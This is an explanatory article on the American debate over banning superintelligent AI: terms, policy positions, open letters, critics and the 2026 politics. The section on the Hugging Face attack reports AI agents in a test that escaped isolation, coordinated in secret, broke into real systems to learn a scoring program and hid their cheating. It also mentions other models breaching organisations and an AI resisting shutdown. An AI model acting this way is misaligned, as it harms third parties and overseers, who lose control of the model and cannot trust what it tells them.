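# The public and political debate over whether to build superintelligent AI, and how it became a partisan issue

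## What does it mean to argue about whether to build superintelligence?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that surpasses the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. Researchers do not agree that any such system exists. Many leading AI companies intend to build one within a decade or so, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the statement in October 2025 to call for a prohibition on building superintelligence. For years, mostly computer scientists and philosophers argued about whether anyone should build it. By late 2026, the American president, members of Congress and candidates for office had joined the debate. Participants often misunderstand one another, partly because they use the same few words for different things.

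### The words

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2024 is ordinary now. Frontier models are usually the ones trained with the most computing power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI roughly as capable as a person at most mental work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI.

Recursive self-improvement is a process, rather than a level of ability, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. Some people use the phrase only for the extreme case. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes it as models building more advanced versions of themselves with no human input. The process matters to this debate because it might take developers from AGI to superintelligence faster than governments could react.

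No agreed test or authority determines when a system has passed from one of these stages to the next, so conflicting descriptions of the same stage can both be defensible. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that the AI company OpenAI released a model named Astra on 3 September 2026, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI. Three weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described AGI as "theoretical".

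Superintelligence becomes harder to define when someone tries to write it into law. The Future of Life Institute means systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, initially set a much lower threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September 2026, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could plausibly argue that some existing frontier models already fit. By 23 September, the sponsors had narrowed their description, quoted by Common Dreams, to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". In neither summary did they specify whether the standard is an average person or the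 best expert alive, which would greatly affect which systems the law covers.

They also extended the definition to any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities. An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, also considers how independently a system can act. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill's testing programme would look for systems that operate on their own for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and might modify themselves to escape human control.

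Because ability is so hard to measure, legislators often use computing power instead, counted as the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform while training a model. Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Sanders and Casar would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations. The 2025 bill sets its threshold for an "advanced" system ten times higher, at 10^26, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation. Both thresholds measure what went into a model and only roughly indicate what it can do. Developers also learn to get more ability out of the same computing power, so a threshold that covers only the strongest systems this year may cover too few dangerous ones later.

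On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term covers exactly what the old one covers in federal law, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* says the legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, which would seem to include a spam filter. The order gave Trump's science adviser until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. It did not require anyone to publish the proposal.

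Politicians may not use "superintelligence" in the specialists' sense. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied as though Trump had endorsed a machine that surpasses humanity. Trump may have meant that, but he announced in the same speech that he was renaming AI as a whole, so the sentence is weak evidence of what he thinks about such a machine.

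### From full speed to a ban

Positions on building superintelligence range from no restriction to a lasting prohibition, and they differ in what the law would forbid, to whom, and for how long.

| Position | What it would forbid | To whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as fast as possible | Nothing to developers; often, state rules that slow them | State governments | Indefinitely |
| Company self-policing | Nothing by law; companies promise to test and control their own models | Companies that sign up | Until a company changes its mind |
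| Guardrails | Developing or releasing frontier models without required steps, such as audits, incident reports and a means of shutdown | Developers of covered models | For as long as development continues |
| Pacing | Advancing faster than an agreed rate | Ideally all leading developers, in every relevant country | While the agreement holds |
| Pause | Developing systems above some threshold | Anyone working above it | Until stated conditions are met |
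| Ban | Building superintelligence; other AI stays legal | Everyone | Lastingly, unless a legislature repeals it |

The Trump administration's statements belong mostly to the top two rows, full speed and self-policing. In the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president credited American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The administration's July 2025 action plan described a race for "global dominance", and officials then believed that a hands-off policy was the best way to win it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Yet the June order also set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*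 noted. In September six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on controls and audits for frontier models. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The two positions are easy to hold together, though they differ on whether companies should have to make any commitments.

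"Guardrails" is the loosest of the six labels, so voters learn little from a politician's support for guardrails unless she specifies which ones. At the light end, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed that the federal standards agency publish guidelines for the safe use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Common Dreams pointed out that the guidelines would be voluntary, which makes the proposal little different from self-policing. At the strict end, a developer would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

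Support for slowing down AI development can depend on what rivals do. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. A month later Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so too. Both remarks appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Until a deal exists, someone who would slow down only with others may behave just like someone who wants full speed, so to tell them apart an observer has to look at what each is doing to bring a deal about.

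A pause can last for a set period or until a condition is met. In a 2023 letter quoted in a draft bill (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), more than a thousand industry leaders and scientists asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would instead last until a new federal department was running and had set rules for reviewing models, so its length would depend on how quickly Congress and the president could staff the department. Opponents might reasonably fear that such a pause would never end.

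Even "ban" has two meanings. The signatories of the 2025 statement want a conditional ban, close to a very long pause, that stays until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read this as a call not to build it for now (*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi). Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, meaning one that lasts until a later Congress votes otherwise. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

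Their bill combines a ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced AI, and guardrails for whatever follows the pause. Landes complained that headlines reduce these to a single demand. The complaint is fair, because someone can support one part without supporting the others. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the two sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously and that he wanted "a more measured approach".

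### Three other arguments about AI

Politicians and journalists often treat three other disputes as part of this one: what chatbots do to children, what AI does to jobs, and where companies may put data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which they train and run AI. A rough way to distinguish these three is that people would still have reason to worry about them even if nobody ever built anything more capable than today's models.

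Rules on chatbots and children concern products already on sale and would apply to weak and strong models alike, so a legislator can support them and still want fast development. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, offered a bill, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, "to promote innovation in artificial intelligence and safeguard children", among other aims. Concerns about jobs are harder to separate from the debate over superintelligence. Employers can replace workers with existing software, but the Future of Life Institute also lists "human economic obsolescence" among its reasons for opposing superintelligence. Someone who worries about layoffs next year may support the same bill as someone who worries that human labour will lose all value, though they disagree about what the problem is.

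Data centres cause the most confusion because they are partly linked to superintelligence. Developers need them to train frontier models, so a national halt to construction would probably slow those developers down. Sanders's draft bill for a halt quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence. But in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, its sponsors also spoke of protecting the environment, communities and workers. Most people who fight a data centre are trying to stop one building, which may just move to the next county if their town refuses it. Of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026, about 33 restrictive ones passed, and Landes attributes those votes mainly to electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

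Someone can therefore oppose data centres without opposing superintelligence, or the reverse. A homeowner may oppose a data centre two miles away and hope that OpenAI builds superintelligence somewhere else. A county official may welcome the same data centre for its tax revenue, expect it to run ordinary business software, and want Congress to ban superintelligence. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reports a Quinnipiac University survey in which 71 per cent of respondents favoured stricter AI guardrails and 73 per cent opposed a new data centre in their community. Neither figure measures support for banning superintelligence, though together they can look like evidence of a single public mood. Data centres also have an unusual mix of opponents, including Sanders, a left-wing independent who sits with the Democrats, and Steve Bannon,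 a former Trump strategist, as Axios noted.

### What a foreign reader needs to know about American politics

In midterm elections, held halfway through a president's four-year term, voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won both houses in November, so Trump will face a Democratic Congress in January 2027. He can still veto the bills it passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so a pause or ban would need either his signature or many Republican votes.

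Preemption is a federal measure that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. States can regulate AI companies that do business within their borders, so a supporter of fast development may want a federal law mainly to block state laws. Trump pursued that aim in December 2025 with the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

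A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money but may not coordinate with candidates. The law caps donations to candidates themselves, so an AI company, or a rich opponent of one, can pay for far more advertising in a race through a super PAC than by giving to the candidate.

### When is an issue partisan?

People call an issue partisan on the strength of quite different evidence. It helps to split the claim into three tests.

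1. *Politicians split by party.* Most Democrats in office take one side and most Republicans the other. The evidence is in votes, sponsorship of bills, executive orders and public statements.
2. *Voters split by party.* Supporters of the two parties give different answers to the same question. The party divide is the gap in percentage points: if 70 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans favour a pause, it is 30 points.
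3. *Parties contest elections over it.* Candidates of one party campaign on the issue against candidates of the other. For this to move votes, the issue needs salience, meaning weight in a voter's choice as distinct from the voter's opinion. A party gains most where it has issue ownership, the belief among voters that it handles the matter better.

In a hypothetical country with two parties, the Reds and the Greens, parliament votes on a bill to move the clocks forward by an hour permanently. The issue passes the first test, because 190 of 200 Reds vote for the bill and 185 of 200 Greens vote against it. It fails the second, because polls find that 52 per cent of Red voters and 50 per cent of Green voters like the idea. It also fails the third, because no candidate mentions clocks in the next campaign and hardly any voter names them as a reason for choosing a party.

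That could change. Suppose the Green leader starts mocking "Red time" at rallies, and her supporters, who had no strong view, adopt hers. Political scientists call such a signal from a trusted leader an elite cue. Within a few months the divide among voters might be 30 points. The clock issue would then pass the second test as well, though it might still not change the result in any seat.

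## How did a question for specialists reach the public?

For about ten years, people who worried about superintelligence tried to reach a wider audience mainly through books and open letters. They asked for more research in 2015, for a six-month pause in 2023 and for a prohibition in 2025. Most of the early signatories were computer scientists, and the later ones included a prince and two evangelical leaders. Then, in July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems, and by September the president and leading Democrats were arguing in public about the danger.

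### A book, and a request for research

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, set out the worry at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine good at AI research could improve itself, and so might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A very intelligent machine would not necessarily share human goals, and almost any goal would give it some reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Its makers might not get a second try, so they would have to work out how to control it before they built it.

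Bostrom thought somebody would probably build such a machine eventually, and he did not call for a ban. He wanted researchers to make progress on control before capability, and developers to cooperate instead of racing. His book is dense, but it found some influential readers. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

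Musk and Bostrom both signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January 2015. The signatories wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and asked for more research towards that end, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, wanted a text that people could sign whether they feared superintelligence or thought the fear overblown.

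Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed the open letter at the start, including all three founders of DeepMind, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity. More than 11,000 people have signed since. They include Yann LeCun, who later became one of the best-known critics of extinction warnings, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes chips that many developers use to train frontier models.

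Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. At the end of 2015 he, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not trust other companies to develop advanced AI safely. In 2021 Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, for similar reasons. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI thus ended up building it, which led to much of the later suspicion about their warnings.

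### Two appeals in the spring of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people could try a capable model for themselves. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute launched its letter asking for a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, among them Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed.

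The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If laboratories did not pause quickly, it said, governments should force them to. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. It explicitly said that AI development in general could continue.

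The letter's signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as about losing control of civilisation. They also objected to companies settling such questions by themselves, and wrote that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Readers could agree with that whatever they thought of the odds of extinction, which probably helped the letter reach people beyond specialists.

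The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that someone had maliciously added false names to the letter before publication, and that not all of the real signatories agreed with the institute about everything. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign this one because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt in *Time* magazine on the day the letter was launched.

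No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter's call for a six-month halt to training runs. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter was more successful as publicity, because it gave newspapers a simple story in which famous technologists were asking their own industry to stop.

The second appeal, organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, came on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested that length because every extra demand in a longer letter would give somebody a reason not to sign.

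According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks from AI seriously, because experts found those risks hard to talk about. Common knowledge here means that many people hold the same opinion and each knows that the others hold it. A professor who thinks she is alone in worrying about extinction may keep quiet to protect her reputation, and a public list of signatories shows her that others share her worry.

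According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the statement's signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. Leaders from Meta, the owner of Facebook, did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded publicly that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and reporters asked the White House press secretary about it.

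The sentence contained no policy, so the head of an AI company could sign it and still train a larger model. That made it a weaker demand than the pause letter. But it did more to make the subject respectable, because a minister who mentioned extinction could now cite eminent scientists and the AI companies themselves.

### What critics answered in 2023

Some critics thought talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. The first footnote of the pause letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Within days, all four publicly rejected the letter. In their view, its signatories dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected what companies were doing now, such as exploiting workers, spreading biased or false output and concentrating power. Human Rights Watch also urged scientists to focus on known risks.

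The argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms is partly a claim about attention, so researchers can test it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about artificial intelligence do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the distraction argument among ordinary readers. It doesn't settle whether editors and legislators, who have limited time, drop one subject when they take up the other.

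Others called the warnings marketing. Matteo Wong made a version of this argument in *The Atlantic* in June 2023, under the headline "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". When the head of a company says that his product might end the world, he also tells investors how powerful it is. He may welcome regulation too, if a rich company can afford to comply and a new competitor can't.

The marketing argument is reasonable when applied to Altman or Amodei, but much weaker when applied to Hinton, who had left Google that May to speak freely, or Bengio, a university professor. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can have a commercial reason to advertise a real danger.

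Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued against slowing AI down. Like the company heads, he had money at stake. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI will cure diseases and prevent accidents. He called deaths caused by such delay a form of murder.

Andreessen also listed ideas he considered enemies of progress, including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". People like Bostrom and people like Gebru had spent the year arguing with each other about which dangers mattered, and Andreessen treated both groups as opponents. His manifesto remains one of the best-known arguments for building as fast as possible.

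### The demand hardens in 2025

Companies kept releasing stronger models through 2024 and 2025, and people who had expected the request for a six-month pause to do some good came to see it as quaint. In little more than five weeks in the autumn of 2025, campaigners made three new appeals, all stricter than those of 2023.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in mid-September. They argue that developers train modern AI systems rather than write them line by line, and cannot read or choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made by anything like present methods would pursue goals of its own and kill everyone, because people would be in its way.

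The two want an international treaty that stops further progress towards superintelligence. Governments would monitor every large collection of advanced chips, and it would be illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. Governments would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by force. Soares had signed the 2023 pause letter, which called for a temporary halt, and two and a half years later he was calling for a treaty enforced by military means.

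The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Many reviewers disliked it, and plenty of AI researchers who worry about extinction think its authors are far too certain. Still, readers could now find a plain-English case for the most extreme position in the debate at an airport bookshop.

On 22 September Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations General Assembly. The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses of AI and which actions by AI systems to prohibit, and to enforce the agreement. It gave examples of possible red lines, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons or on superhuman persuasion aimed at whole populations, but did not specify which ones governments should adopt.

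More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and over 300 have now signed. They include eleven former heads of state or ministers and several senior employees of AI companies, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. A number of signatories are Chinese, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and the Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

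The American government responded within days, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". An agreement that binds the leading developers would achieve little without the United States, where most of them are based. The signatories' deadline is 31 December 2026.

A month after Ressa's speech, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October. Its signatories want a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

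The demand for public consent was new in the 2025 text, absent from both the research letter of 2015 and the extinction sentence of 2023. Even if scientists unanimously agreed that superintelligence was safe, the proposed ban would stay in place until most people wanted it lifted. The signatories did not specify how to measure scientific agreement or public support, whether by a vote, a survey or an act of a legislature.

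The letter drew press coverage mostly because of who signed it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, listed five Nobel laureates beside Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's most senior military officer under presidents of both parties. Other signatories included two evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

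The signatories gave different reasons for signing, and a coalition this varied can agree on a one-sentence statement much more easily than on a bill. The actor Stephen Fry feared a power that nobody could understand or control. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, complained about companies that "groom our kids" and turn people into "slop junkies", an objection to products already on sale. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights.

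The statement's supporters did not all agree that it was a ban. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, read it narrowly in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence*. He took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, without committing supporters to a particular policy in the meantime. The institute said it wanted companies to keep making AI tools for medicine, energy and education.

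The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but they were not among the signatories the institute announced in 2025. Signing the earlier sentence had not required them to change their work, while signing the 2025 statement would have meant supporting a law against what some of them said they were trying to build.

Some of the coverage came from outlets with ties to the campaign. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, for example, discloses that the Future of Life Institute funds the outlet's publisher. But Bloomberg and many other news organisations with no such link also reported the statement.

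### The attack on Hugging Face

In January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei again warned about AI, writing in a 38-page essay that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that superhuman AI could do damage on the scale of a civilisation. The essay got attention, but it was still a prediction, whereas six months later people had an incident to argue about.

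Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, which were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability inside a closed environment. OpenAI described the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

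METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published its own *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood Research, another outside group, published a report on the same day. The main facts therefore come from the victim, the company responsible and independent investigators, which is better evidence than the public usually gets about events inside an AI laboratory.

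Some news reports got details of the story wrong. Hugging Face was the target, but The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* calls the event an "OpenAI-Hugging Face experiment", as if the two companies had planned it together.

The attack showed that agents given an ordinary task can pursue it by means their developer never allowed, that they can do so in large groups, and that a leading company's barriers were not good enough to stop them. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to figure out how the test's scoring program worked. I think this is less sinister than the phrase "rogue AI" suggests, but it isn't reassuring.

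 An agent needs no wish for power to do damage if breaking into a company helps it to a better score.

The attack is poor evidence for larger claims. The agents were not superintelligent, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they had lasting plans of their own. Weak security at OpenAI could also deserve much of the blame. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto raises the possibility that industry-wide negligence led to the summer's hacks, but thinks the cause hardly matters for the politics. Negligence and loss of control are compatible explanations, because careless security is one way people might lose control of a capable system.

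Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests".

### A resignation and an essay

The next warnings came from inside the industry. Employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Then, in early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned on social media that AI could kill everyone. NDTV (September 2026) reported that he left before his equity had vested. His warning is therefore harder to explain as marketing than warnings from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

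Coxon's post went viral, and the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* that it prompted Amodei to publish his own call for a slowdown on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, however, Amodei (2026) says he had changed his mind "over the last few months", both because of the attack on Hugging Face and because developers were increasingly using AI to build better AI, which had sped up progress sharply since about the start of the summer. Both accounts could be right if the attack persuaded him and the post affected when he published.

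His main demand is that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He is not asking anyone to stop training models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, and he proposes three steps to gain that time.

First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so they could check whether it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Next, leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Until then, Amodei wants to keep advanced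 chips out of China so that a slowdown does not give China the lead.

Newspapers widely quoted a forecast from the essay. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating from an attack on one company, and nobody has shown that swarms could progress from that to taking over the internet so quickly.

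Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. The Los Angeles Times reported that he also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until 2027, citing safety. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Musk soon qualified his support. He said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little to address either of Amodei's reasons for slowing down, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being run in an internal test.

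On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a joint slowdown and mentioned that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat (September 2026), "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns". On this view each company can decide for itself when to wait, but Amodei worries that a company that waits alone will suffer commercially.

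Critics also questioned the companies' motives again. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, told the companies to slow down if they liked and to stop pretending that they needed permission. He accused them of wanting a cartel, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Safety campaigners criticised Anthropic for a different reason. After Amodei published a second essay in November, with principles for legislation, Mowshowitz argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and gives its competitors a reason to race as well.

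### How much did public attention change?

Signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence are one possible measure, though a poor one. There were 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote about the statement, and the Center for AI Safety later put the number at over 50,000. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015. It publishes the running total without dates, so that figure alone cannot show how many people signed because of the attack on Hugging Face or Amodei's essay.

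The signature count has other weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's earlier total of 71,390 included 5,000 names that the campaign group Ekō had collected. The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and a campaign can bring in signatures without any news event. People who sign petitions are unusually motivated, and anyone in the world can sign this one. A count of news stories or internet searches would better show what the wider public noticed.

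Politicians' behaviour is clearer evidence that the subject had become more prominent. On Thursday 10 September, two days before the essay, Obama told a Democratic fundraiser that the party should start "a very public conversation" about AI. Hillary Clinton said on television the next morning that the technology was "too dangerous" for partisan paralysis. By Monday Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He was now answering the heads of AI companies himself, whereas in 2023 reporters had asked a press secretary what the White House thought of a one-sentence statement.

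## What are the main arguments for and against building it?

Most of the arguments that politicians took up in September 2026 predated the events that alarmed them. Max Tegmark and Dean Ball had debated many of these arguments in late 2025, in a podcast that The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* reproduces. Tegmark, whose institute had just released the Statement on Superintelligence, defended a prohibition. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI action plan, opposed it.

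### The case against building

One argument against building superintelligence is that people might not be able to control it. Proponents of this argument say that a system better than people at every mental task would also be better at getting around the restraints people put on it, that nobody has a reliable way to make such a system do what its makers want, and that a failure could be permanent because the system could stop people from correcting it. They conclude that nobody should build one until there is a reliable way to control it. Tegmark holds this view and says developers are closer to working out how to build superintelligence than how to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that failure is almost certain.

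Supporters of a ban now cite the summer's incidents as evidence. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's system also got into four other public services, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a badly configured test gave it internet access. These cases are good evidence that developers cannot reliably control the agents they already have, but weaker evidence that a failure would be permanent, since people found the agents and stopped them.

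Ball replies that people learn to control a technology by building it. He argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so they have to build at least large parts of it and study them in a constrained setting. He changes his mind when he sees a specific danger. In 2024 he opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks because he doubted that more training on internet text would produce a model able to help someone make a bioweapon. Then OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and results in biology and hacking improved sharply. A year later he supported a narrower bill. He has seen no comparable evidence for human extinction, and when the host asked him for a probability he said 0.01 per cent. He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious.

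Waiting for evidence works well if the first serious failure is small enough to learn from. Ball expects it to be, but Tegmark thinks it may not be.

The argument about consent is that people who would bear a deadly risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it, even if the risk is fairly small. Superintelligence would expose everybody to such a risk, and the companies have not asked, so the argument concludes that they should stop until the public agrees. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter held this view, and *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to halt data centres, quotes their question: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

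One answer is that people already have a say through elections. Ball told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that a democratic government is meant to be reactive, with the state responding to impulses the public feels first. A harder objection is that the public does not have a single interest. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. If a majority made up of healthy people votes to wait, it decides for them too, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world. The argument gives companies a strong reason to ask for consent, but does not settle whom they should ask or how large a majority would be enough.

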